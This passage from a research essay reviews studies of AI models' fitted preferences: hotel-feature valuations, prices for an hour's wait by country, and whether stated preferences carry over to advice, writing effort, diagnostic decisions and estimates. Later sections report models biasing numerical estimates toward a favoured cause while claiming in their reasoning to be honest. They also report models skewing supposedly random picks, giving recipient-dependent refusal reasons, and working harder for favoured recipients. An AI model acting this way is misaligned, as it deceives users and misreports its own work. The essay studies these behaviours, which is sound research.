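Dividing a feature's coefficient by the price coefficient cancels the arbitrary unit of utility and gives the feature's value in money. This value is less sensitive to noise than the exchange rates between lives, which depend exponentially on a gap in utility. If noise inflates the gap by 20%, the money value rises by 20%, but a rate of ten lives to one becomes sixteen to one. However, a weak reaction to price makes every feature look enormously valuable, just as a flat slope distorts the exchange rates.

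### The same rooms, presented differently

Reusens and colleagues repeated the experiment with options A and B swapped. Each cell below gives the price in Hong Kong dollars in the original order, then in the swapped order. The last column comes from a 2015 study of hotel guests, whose design they used.

| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Human guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Club access | 1,874 / 1,529 | 1,349 / 1,473 | 849 / 725 | 437 |
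| Refundable booking | 1,616 / 1,234 | 712 / 747 | 439 / 403 | 122 |
| Smartphone | 1,287 / 1,259 | 377 / 378 | 128 / 190 | 164 |
| Harbour view | 511 / 193 | 116 / 365 | 264 / 241 | 771 |
| Wine and beer in the minibar | 325 / 517 | 304 / 211 | 165 / 157 | 226 |
| One floor higher | 8 / 28 | 11 / 4 | 11 / 11 | 22 |

Every price is positive, and every model's highest price is for club access in both orders. GPT-4o's three highest prices changed by less than 10%, but prices for less valued features changed more. Its price for a harbour view tripled, which means little because its response to the view in the first order was too weak to distinguish from zero. Two of Llama's prices are extrapolations. No two rooms differed in price by more than HK$1,600, so no single choice could show that Llama would pay HK$1,874 for club access.

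A constant tendency to pick one letter can't explain these changes, because the logit model has a separate term for it. The same division converts that term into money. For Llama, being option A was worth about HK$960 in the first order and HK$660 in the second, more than the harbour view was worth in either order. For the other two models, the letter was never worth more than about HK$150.

When the room descriptions were reworded in three ways, Gemini's prices stayed close together, GPT-4o's spread further apart and some of Llama's became negative. With a new set of room pairs, Gemini's prices were again the steadiest and Llama's the least steady. Prices at a temperature of 0.7 were similar to those at 0. Quoting the rooms in US dollars also made little difference overall, although GPT-4o's price for the club then rose above Llama's.

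Lengthening or shortening the descriptions had much larger effects. The original prompt described the club as serving breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant. When the researchers cut this description, the price of club access roughly halved in all three models. When they added famous people's boats and beautiful sunsets to the harbour view, the view's price nearly doubled in Gemini and more than quadrupled in the other two. For GPT-4o, that increase would also change the ranking, lifting the view above a refundable booking.

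Reusens and colleagues treat this as a weakness that hotels could exploit. The warning is fair, but breakfast has value, and a person who learned that the club included it might also pay more. A better test of length would add words with no value. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) did this with a shopping assistant, adding a sentence about a printed serial number to the description of one of two equivalent pairs of headphones. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the pair with the extra sentence 99% of the time. Raising that pair's price by about 2% reduced this to half the time, so the extra words were worth very little money, at least in that setting.

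Information about the user could make the prices absurd. When the prompt described a business traveller whose company paid for everything, Gemini's price for club access rose from HK$849 to HK$92,562, about 29 times the cost of the most expensive room. An increase makes sense, since the traveller had no reason to save money, but the method divides by a price coefficient that was close to zero here, so the size of the figure is not a meaningful valuation. When the researchers added three past choices of the more expensive room, Gemini began to prefer higher prices, and the method produced negative values for every feature.

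The three models in the table are also a selected group. Reusens and colleagues tested four smaller models but left them out because the logit model explained their choices poorly, they tended to pick the first room, or their choices seemed to favor higher prices. The finding of stable prices therefore applies only to some larger models, and only where price strongly affects their choices.

### An hour's wait in 193 countries

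*A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) asked about money more directly. The model acted as an assistant to a user who had just arrived at an appointment, and it had to accept or decline a payment for waiting 60 minutes. The researchers varied only the user's country and the payment, using 49 amounts from $1 to $25. Each question contained one offer and allowed only "Yes" or "No". They defined the price of the hour as the payment at which a fitted curve gives a 50% chance of "Yes", and recorded prices outside the range as the nearer limit, $1 or $25.

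They tested five models with three versions of the prompt. The table gives average prices in US dollars for four of the six continents, with the standard deviation across the three versions.

| Model | Africa | South America | Asia | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 1.1 ± 0.0 | 1.6 ± 0.3 | 2.7 ± 0.1 | 6.3 ± 0.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.3 ± 0.8 | 3.0 ± 0.8 | 3.7 ± 0.9 | 6.6 ± 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.6 ± 4.1 | 6.5 ± 6.0 | 5.5 ± 5.5 | 8.8 ± 9.0 |
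| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 ± 10.0 | 16.8 ± 8.2 | 16.1 ± 8.3 | 20.7 ± 6.8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 16.5 ± 7.5 | 15.4 ± 8.4 | 16.2 ± 7.7 | 18.5 ± 6.0 |

Europe has the highest average in all five models, and Africa the lowest in all but Mistral Large 3. An hour in Europe costs nearly six times as much as an hour in Africa for GLM-5.2, but only 1.1 times as much for Mistral Large 3. Differences between single countries can be larger. In preliminary runs, GLM-5.2's price was less than $1 for a user in Afghanistan and about $11 to $13.50 for one in Switzerland.

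GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro were the most stable across the three prompts. GLM's perfect stability in Africa is partly due to the $1 floor, which hides any changes below it, but its prices for Asia and Europe were well above the floor and also changed little. GPT-5.4 Mini's prices were almost flat across the world with the first prompt, though slightly higher in Europe, but differed clearly between continents with the second and third. The first prompt's phrase "is located in" probably doesn't explain the flat prices. It could describe a visitor, whereas the second prompt has "lives in", but the third prompt also gives only the user's location and still produced differences between continents.

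With the third prompt, Mistral reached the $25 cap in all 193 countries, and Claude Haiku 4.5 reached it in most of them. A flat line at the cap may mean that an hour is worth more than $25 everywhere, or that this wording made "No" the default answer, much as some models default to "A". Swapping the options can't reveal this habit in a yes-or-no question. Researchers could instead reverse the situation, so that the user has to wait unless the assistant pays to avoid it. A habit of answering "No" would then make the hour appear to be worth little.

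*Cash or Comfort?* (Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method and gives another reason to be careful with refusals. Several models turned down €1,000 for waiting zero minutes, and some explained that the offer seemed suspicious. Stability under rewording in English also doesn't guarantee stability in other languages. Llama 3.3 70B's price for an hour's wait stayed between €0.92 and €0.96 in every English version of the prompt, but rose above €1,000 in Chinese. The experiments by He and colleagues used only English, so the steadiness of GLM and DeepSeek might not extend to other languages.

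### Local wages or human worth?

Low prices in Africa and high ones in Europe may reflect differences in income rather than in how important a model treats people's time as being. Economists often value an hour by what a person could earn in it, and an assistant deciding for a user has to guess what that user would accept. This explanation fits the two steadiest models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for which average daily income accounts for 84% and 82% of the variation in prices between countries. It accounts for less than 40% in each of the other three models. A dollar also buys more in most poor countries, so compensation of equal real value would take fewer dollars there.

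Wealth doesn't explain the whole pattern. He and colleagues fitted a line relating each model's prices to GDP per person, adjusted for local prices. On average across the models, about half of African countries were above the line, so Africa's low prices are roughly what the line predicts. In Asia and South America, only about a quarter of countries were above it.

A model that cared less about poor people would also give prices that rise with income. To separate the two explanations, researchers could state the same wage for users in different countries and see whether the gap remains. *Valuing Time in Silicon* (Yan, Liu and Yin, 2025) instead stated different wages within one country. GPT-4o ranked 13 driving routes that differed in cost, duration and whether there were trucks on the road. When the traveller's hourly wage rose from $15 to $50, the value of an hour saved rose only from $6.74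 to $8.77, so GPT-4o evidently takes a stated wage into account, but weakly.

He et al. take no position on whether equal or unequal payments would be fairer. In any case, a low price for a person's time is poor evidence that a model places a low value on the person. GPT-4o's exchange rates between lives put Nigeria at the top, while four of these five newer models put Africa at the bottom.

### Sign, rank and size

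The sign of a valuation is the most robust part of these results. All three larger models in the hotel experiment preferred better rooms and lower prices in both orders. The exceptions came mainly from Llama's rewordings and from prompts that presented the user as very thrifty or free to spend. For a student on a tight budget, for example, Llama and GPT-4o put a negative price on a harbour view, but they chose the cheaper room more than 95% of the time, which left little evidence of how they valued anything else. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that three shopping models all favoured lower prices and better ratings but differed in how strongly they responded to other features. GPT-4.1 valued a platform's "Overall Pick" label as much as a 65% price rise, and Gemini 2.5 Flash as much as a 138% rise. In the experiment on waiting, the gap between Europe and Africa disappeared under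 one of Mistral's prompts, but no model's average reversed it.

Rankings were more stable at the extremes than in the middle. Club access stayed first when the options were swapped, and Europe came first for every model, while minibars, views and the middle continents changed places. Rankings can also depend on the method of measurement. Buecheler and colleagues compared two sales messages by how often GPT-4o chose the product at equal prices, and by how large a price rise each message could offset. "Only a few left in stock" won 95% of the equal-price choices, but a price rise of 1.6% cancelled its effect. "9 out of 10 buyers keep it", set against the same fact stated as returns, won only 72%, but cancelling its effect took a rise of 22.3%.

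How much the price moved depended on the model. GLM-5.2's price for a European hour and Gemini's for club access both moved by around 15%, which is steady enough to be useful. Buecheler and colleagues found moderate variation when they worded the same request four ways. A claim that over 10,000 customers had chosen the headphones was worth between 10.2% and 17.7% of the price to GPT-4o, depending on the wording. They recommend trusting the ranking and the rough size, but not the exact percentage.

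Even a consistent valuation may depend on the prices shown. Yan and colleagues multiplied the costs of all the routes by five without changing the journey times. For a female graduate in her twenties who earned $25 an hour and was travelling on business, their fitted equation gives GPT-4o a value of time of about $11 an hour on the cheapest menu and about $43 on the most expensive. The value still rose with income and was still lower for leisure than for business. People's valuations also move towards the prices they are offered, but that doesn't make either figure the true one.

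He and colleagues avoided this problem by showing one offer at a time. The hotel prices are more exposed to it because every room's price came from the same range. The test with US dollars doesn't rule it out, since a model that compared each price only with the others on offer would give equivalent answers in any currency. Doubling every room's price in Hong Kong dollars would show whether GPT-4o still valued the club at HK$1,350 or at twice as much.

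## Whether stated preferences carry over to behaviour

GPT-4o's hotel room choices were hypothetical, so a bad choice had no consequences for the model. To test whether utilities predict a model's behaviour, researchers have to give it a task other than choosing between two descriptions. Mazeika and colleagues tried one such test in the 2025 study.

### Which painting to save from a fire

*Utility Engineering* asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum they would save from a fire if they could save only one. The models answered in their own words, and the researchers checked whether they had named the option with the highest fitted utility. Llama 3.1 8B chose that option on 36.6% of the questions. The share rose with models' MMLU scores and passed 60% for the largest models.

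The 60% score is hard to interpret without the number of options per question, which the description of the test leaves out. A model that chose at random among k options would name the top one with probability 1/k, so 60% is barely above chance with two options and six times chance with ten. Even a score well above chance could reflect fame, because some paintings are much more famous than others, and a model that names the most famous one in both formats will give matching answers whatever it values. One way to check is to test whether one model's utilities predict another model's free answers as well as the second model's own utilities do. If they do, the score mostly reflects what all models have read about paintings. The score is also too harsh in one respect, because a model that always named its second favourite would get zero even though most of its ranking had carried over.

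Mazeika and colleagues call the result utility maximisation, and conclude that models increasingly use their utilities to guide decisions. The test removes the letters, the order of the options and the limit of two answers, so it is decent evidence that the top of the ranking doesn't come from the A-or-B format. It is weak evidence about action. A utility maximiser acts to bring about the outcome it ranks highest, but here the model only states which outcome it would choose, and no painting is at risk. A person with opinions about paintings could also answer two questionnaires consistently without being willing to rescue a painting from a fire.

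### Advice about donations

Advice is a more useful test, because giving it is a large part of what these models do. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied five frontier models from two unnamed developers. The models compared 72 possible donation recipients in pairs and also ranked 36 of them in a single list. The two rankings correlated at 0.91 to 0.92. In separate conversations, a user asked which of two recipients to give money to. The ranking implied by this advice correlated with the preference ranking at 0.94 to 0.98. When the user wanted to divide $100,000 among 36 recipients, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91.

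The figures are this high partly because the questions are so alike. A model could answer both "which do you prefer?" and "which should I donate to?" from the same general impression of the recipients, without caring who gets the money. The advice is still the behaviour that matters to the user, who would send real money by following it. The design also resembles one of the tests a reader of the 2025 preprint had asked for, in which a model compares charities, but it doesn't measure exchange rates between lives.

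When Slama and colleagues removed the wording that discouraged refusals, all five models also refused more often for recipients they preferred less (correlations of 0.57 to 0.83). Three of the models gave different reasons depending on the recipient. They called the decision personal in 96% to 99% of refusals for the most preferred quarter of recipients, but in only 51% to 61% for the least preferred quarter, where they claimed neutrality much more often.

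Preferences had much less effect on how well the models worked. In one experiment, the models answered yes-or-no questions about short passages to help a user whose correct answers would win a donation for a named recipient. Two models were more accurate when they liked the recipient, one was less accurate, and two showed no clear relationship. In the model with the strongest link, accuracy rose fairly consistently with preference (a correlation of 0.64), but only from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred. Preferences made no detectable difference on longer tasks with web searches and computer security puzzles, but these tests used only ten recipients and could have missed a small effect.

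### Writing for a preferred outcome

Effort makes little difference on yes-or-no questions, since a model that understands the passage will usually answer correctly. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* used tasks in which quality varies more: persuasive essays, grant proposal abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese.

Zhou and Ackerman began by repeating the forced-choice procedure on seven models, with the high held-out accuracy already described (0.944 on average). The country rankings followed a familiar pattern, with saving 60 people from the Democratic Republic of Congo or Ethiopia near the top and saving one person from Russia or Saudi Arabia near the bottom. Within each religion, species or country, fitted utility rose almost perfectly with the number saved, with an average rank correlation of 0.9998. These models evidently do not have the problem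 with quantities seen in the rerun of the 2025 code, where $600,000 ranked above $800,000.

The researchers then offered the outcomes as incentives. They told the model that it was in a competition and that, if the judges picked its text as the best, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. The two versions of the prompt differed only in that outcome, which came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version and the bottom third in the other. A panel of three other models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 mini) compared the two texts in both orders without seeing the outcomes, and could call a tie.

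The text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the decided comparisons, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. If utilities worked as incentives, it should have won clearly more than half. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage.

That result would mean little if the judges couldn't tell good work from bad, or if nothing in the prompt could change the quality of the writing. Three further experiments checked for these problems. In the first, both prompts promised funding for a children's hospital, but only one told the model to make the greatest possible effort. In the second, the prompt called the model either "world-class" or "skilled" at the task. The third compared a competition whose sponsor would fund something harmful, such as research into bioweapons aimed at particular ethnic groups, with a competition that had no sponsor. The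 researchers removed its refusals before judging.

| Text whose wins are counted | Compared with | All tasks | Essays | Grant abstracts | Failure reports | Translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% |
| Told to make the greatest effort | No such instruction | 76.8% | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% |
| Called "world-class" | Called "skilled" | 61.2% | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% |
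| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% |

The texts changed in the same way as the verdicts. The instruction to make an effort added 17 words to the average essay and 66 to the average failure report, and the vocabulary became more varied. A preferred outcome added only 0.3 words to the average essay and 1.6 to the average failure report. Its effect came closest to showing in grant abstracts, with 4.7 extra words and a win rate of 53.8%, but with so many comparisons, neither result is convincing.

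Only 3,865 of the 8,400 comparisons between preferred and dispreferred outcomes produced a winner. If each tie counts as half a win, the advantage of the preferred outcome shrinks to about half a percentage point. The experiment rules out an effect close to that of asking the model to try harder, but not one as small as Slama and colleagues found in reading comprehension.

### Could a utility maximiser produce the same result?

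The null result covers preferences that almost anyone would endorse as well as the strange ones. The high-ranked outcome often saved more lives than the low-ranked one and also benefited a different group, yet the models still didn't respond to the difference. This makes it less likely that ordinary values motivate the models while the rankings by nationality are superficial.

There is a serious objection, however. Suppose that extra effort raises the chance of winning by Δp and costs the model c. An agent that maximises expected utility will make the effort if

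Δp × [ U(outcome) − U(no outcome) ] > c

If such an agent loses nothing by making an effort, it should do its best for any outcome that is better than none. It would write equally good essays to save one person and to save sixty, so the experiment would find no difference. The fitted utilities do not show which outcomes are better than none, because zero is set at the average of the list. DeepSeek V3.2's fitted utility for saving one Russian was −1.66, but that doesn't mean it would rather save nobody.

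The other experiments largely answer this objection. Telling the models to try harder improved the essay for the children's hospital 84% of the time, whereas a maximiser with no reason to save effort would already have written its best essay. The models also wrote no better for high-ranked outcomes, including saving 1,000 people, than for a competition with nothing at stake.

One could still argue that the effort instruction is the wrong comparison, because developers train these models to obey commands. Its effect shows that the models could do better, but not that they have motives which a better incentive would engage. The same objection applies to the "world-class" prompt, which describes a character for the model to play. Zhou and Ackerman also tried the incentives on standard tests and found no reliable effect. On the coding test LiveCodeBench, for instance, models solved 57.7% of problems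 for a preferred outcome, 59.5% for a dispreferred one and 57.3% with no outcome offered. But urging models to try harder had not raised their scores on such tests either, so these results add little. Slama and colleagues' longer tasks may have had the same limitation.

The harmful outcomes are harder to reconcile with the conclusion that preferences have no influence on effort. Zhou and Ackerman chose them without consulting the models' rankings, but the models would presumably rank them at the very bottom. These outcomes are also plausibly worse than no outcome at all, in which case a maximiser should hold back under the formula. Some of the policies may have had a similar effect. The preferred side won 57.3% of the comparisons in the tenth with the largest utility gaps. The researchers traced this to policies, where models seemed to write worse for the ones they disliked, such as a national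 ban on abortion. Across the whole range, however, the win rate did not rise reliably with the gap.

Models may have no drive towards what they like but some reluctance to help with what they dislike. Or the harmful wording may trigger the caution that produces refusals, but too mildly for the filters to catch. Essays written for harmful outcomes were about 15 words shorter, which fits both explanations. Testing outcomes that are clearly bad but unrelated to safety training, such as a museum losing its collection, would help to tell the two explanations apart.

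### Costs inferred from decisions

Another way to look for preferences in behaviour is to see which mistakes a model tries hardest to avoid. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, gave models descriptions of patients who might have heart disease, diabetes or one of two childhood conditions. The model could diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer the decision. In a separate conversation it estimated the probability p that the patient was ill. The expected costs of the three decisions are then

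- (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm, for a diagnosis
- p × the cost of a missed illness, for ruling it out
- a fixed cost, for deferring

Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed illness and 0.5 for a deferral. At a 10% probability of illness, ruling it out has the lowest expected penalty, 0.4. At 20%, ruling it out and diagnosing it both have an expected penalty of 0.8, so deferring is better. At 60%, diagnosing it is best, with an expected penalty of 0.4. The probabilities at which a model switches from one decision to another therefore show the ratios between its penalties. The researchers estimated these ratios with a logit model, which allows for noise, and then asked each model what ratios it would use. The table gives the share of actual decisions that match each set of ratios.

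| Model | Costs the model reported for the task | Costs it reported for each case | Costs inferred from its decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |

With minimal reasoning, GPT-5's stated costs predicted its decisions less accurately than picking one of the three options at random, which would be right a third of the time. The models generally exaggerated how much worse a missed illness was than a false alarm. For Llama, though, the costs inferred from its decisions hardly differed from those it reported case by case.

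The comparison favours the inferred costs because the researchers fitted them to the same decisions used to test them. Some matches may also be trivial, because in some tasks the models almost always deferred, and a deferral cost near zero predicts that perfectly.

The self-reports in this experiment are numbers that a model gives when asked about its priorities. They are not utilities fitted to many small choices, so a mismatch doesn't show that fitted utilities would fail too. It does support Mazeika and colleagues' view that a model's description of its preferences can differ from the pattern in its choices. But preferences inferred from decisions also depend on how the question is put. When Yamin and colleagues added the model's own probability estimate to the prompt, the models deferred less and the inferred costs changed substantially, even though the estimate gave them no new information.

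*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to testing fitted preferences against decisions. It used preferences fitted to models' answers to predict the results of the last round of several economic games. Because no moves follow that round, planning ahead can't explain a mismatch. Predicted and actual results differed most consistently in how much money the model won for itself. The mismatch in the other player's winnings and in the results for the environment depended on the game and the model.

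### Preferences that change an answer

In some experiments, models act on preferences even when the user has asked them not to. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) asked models for the most accurate estimate they could give of quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet with a friend that would send a donation to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. Another version of the prompt swapped the causes. The threshold was the model's own median estimate without the bet, so an unbiased model's estimates would favour the good cause half the time. GPT-5.6's estimates did so 58% of the time, and those of Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 90% of the time. Claude models often revised their figures until the total favoured the good cause, while claiming in their reasoning that the estimate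 was honest.

The strongest of these biases are far larger than the effect of a preferred outcome in the writing competitions. The choice of models can't be the whole explanation, because Kimi K2.5 was in both studies, and it shifted its estimates towards the good cause but wrote no better for outcomes it ranked highly. The tasks also differ. The model can secure the donation just by moving its estimate past a threshold, and it is told in the prompt which side is good, whereas winning a competition requires writing better than unknown rivals, usually when the choice is between two good outcomes.

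The bet also doesn't use the models' own rankings. Its influence may come more from the words "good" and "bad" than from any stable value. The bias was at or near its highest when the only consequence of landing on the wrong side was that the user and the friend had to run 200 metres naked.

A second experiment by Betley and colleagues did begin with stated preferences, by asking models how much they liked various leisure activities. In separate conversations, a user who couldn't decide between two activities asked the models to pick one at random. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models more often picked the activity they had rated higher, even when they had a tool for generating randomness. The choice is again between two named options, but the user hadn't asked for the model's opinion. In an exploratory experiment, models also put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured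 the recipient. If this result holds up, it is the most direct counterexample to the results on writing.

Wang and colleagues argue that most studies of preferences in AI are limited because the model never faces the consequences of its choice. In their experiments on preferences between tasks, the model had to begin the task it picked. Models chose a short version of a task over a long one more often when the work was tedious, such as alphabetizing words, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. The difference was larger in more capable models. All 20 models also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. Based on the fitted scores, models would choose an otherwise similar question without this problem about 86% of the time.

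The model has to do the task it picks, so these choices are less hypothetical than choices about kayaks. But it picks before it starts, and the experiments don't show whether it would pick differently if it never had to do the work. Preferences about tasks may also be a special case. Zhou and Ackerman point out that a model that says it likes a task may be predicting that it will do the task well. Preferences about the number of lives saved in a distant country have no such connection to the model's performance.

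### Why utilities might fail as incentives

The simplest explanation is that forced choices measure a model's opinions, not its motivation. A model trained on human writing can consistently identify the outcomes people call better without being motivated to work towards them. If so, utilities should predict behaviour in tasks that require the same judgment, but should not affect unrelated work, however high the stakes. This fits the results on donation advice, supposedly random choices between activities, and failed incentives. It doesn't fit the giraffe result, because answering a question about spots doesn't require an opinion on charities.

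Training could instead suppress preferences that would otherwise affect the work. Slama and colleagues suggest that models learn to be helpful so thoroughly that they do a task equally well whoever benefits. If so, preferences should show up in tasks with no clear standard of good work, such as making a rough estimate or a random pick, where nobody can detect bias from a single answer. The gap between stated preferences and behaviour should also be smaller in versions of a model with less of this training, which Zhou and Ackerman did not test. However, the models wrote well below the standard they could reach when urged. Training would have had to make the quality of their writing insensitive to the outcome without raising it to that standard. That is possible, but it is a more complicated explanation than a lack of motivation.

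The third possibility is that the models didn't believe the offer. It is not very plausible that a sponsor will save 1,000 people if an essay wins a competition, and one reader of the study suggested that models can probably tell the scenario is fake. The researchers replied that harmful outcomes did change the writing in the same kind of competition. They added that models that reasoned before writing took the offer at face value much more often than they questioned it. The second reply is stronger, because a model may avoid bioweapons even in a story it knows is invented. The preferred outcomes also failed as incentives for essays when the models could reason first.

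Disbelief does seem to matter in other settings. Betley and colleagues found that adding a note describing the prompt as an evaluation reduced the bias in the estimates on average. Yet most models in that study identified the bet as an attempt to manipulate them, and many still gave biased answers. If disbelief explained the results on writing, modest and realistic stakes should work better than spectacular ones. Another reader proposed a scenario in which a student needs to pass a course to work on saving giant pandas. This is more believable, but it gives the model other reasons to help and makes the benefit to pandas remote.

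Changing the model's activations would avoid the need for a believable story. Gilg and colleagues could shift Gemma's choices between tasks almost completely in either direction by adding a probe's direction to its activations. Applying the same change to the activations for the prize's description while the model writes an essay would make the prize more attractive without altering the prompt. If the essays improved, that would mean the quantity behind the choices could also drive effort, and that the ordinary incentives were too weak or not credible. If the essays stayed the same even though the same change reversed the model's choices between prizes, that would favour the view that the choices express an opinion.
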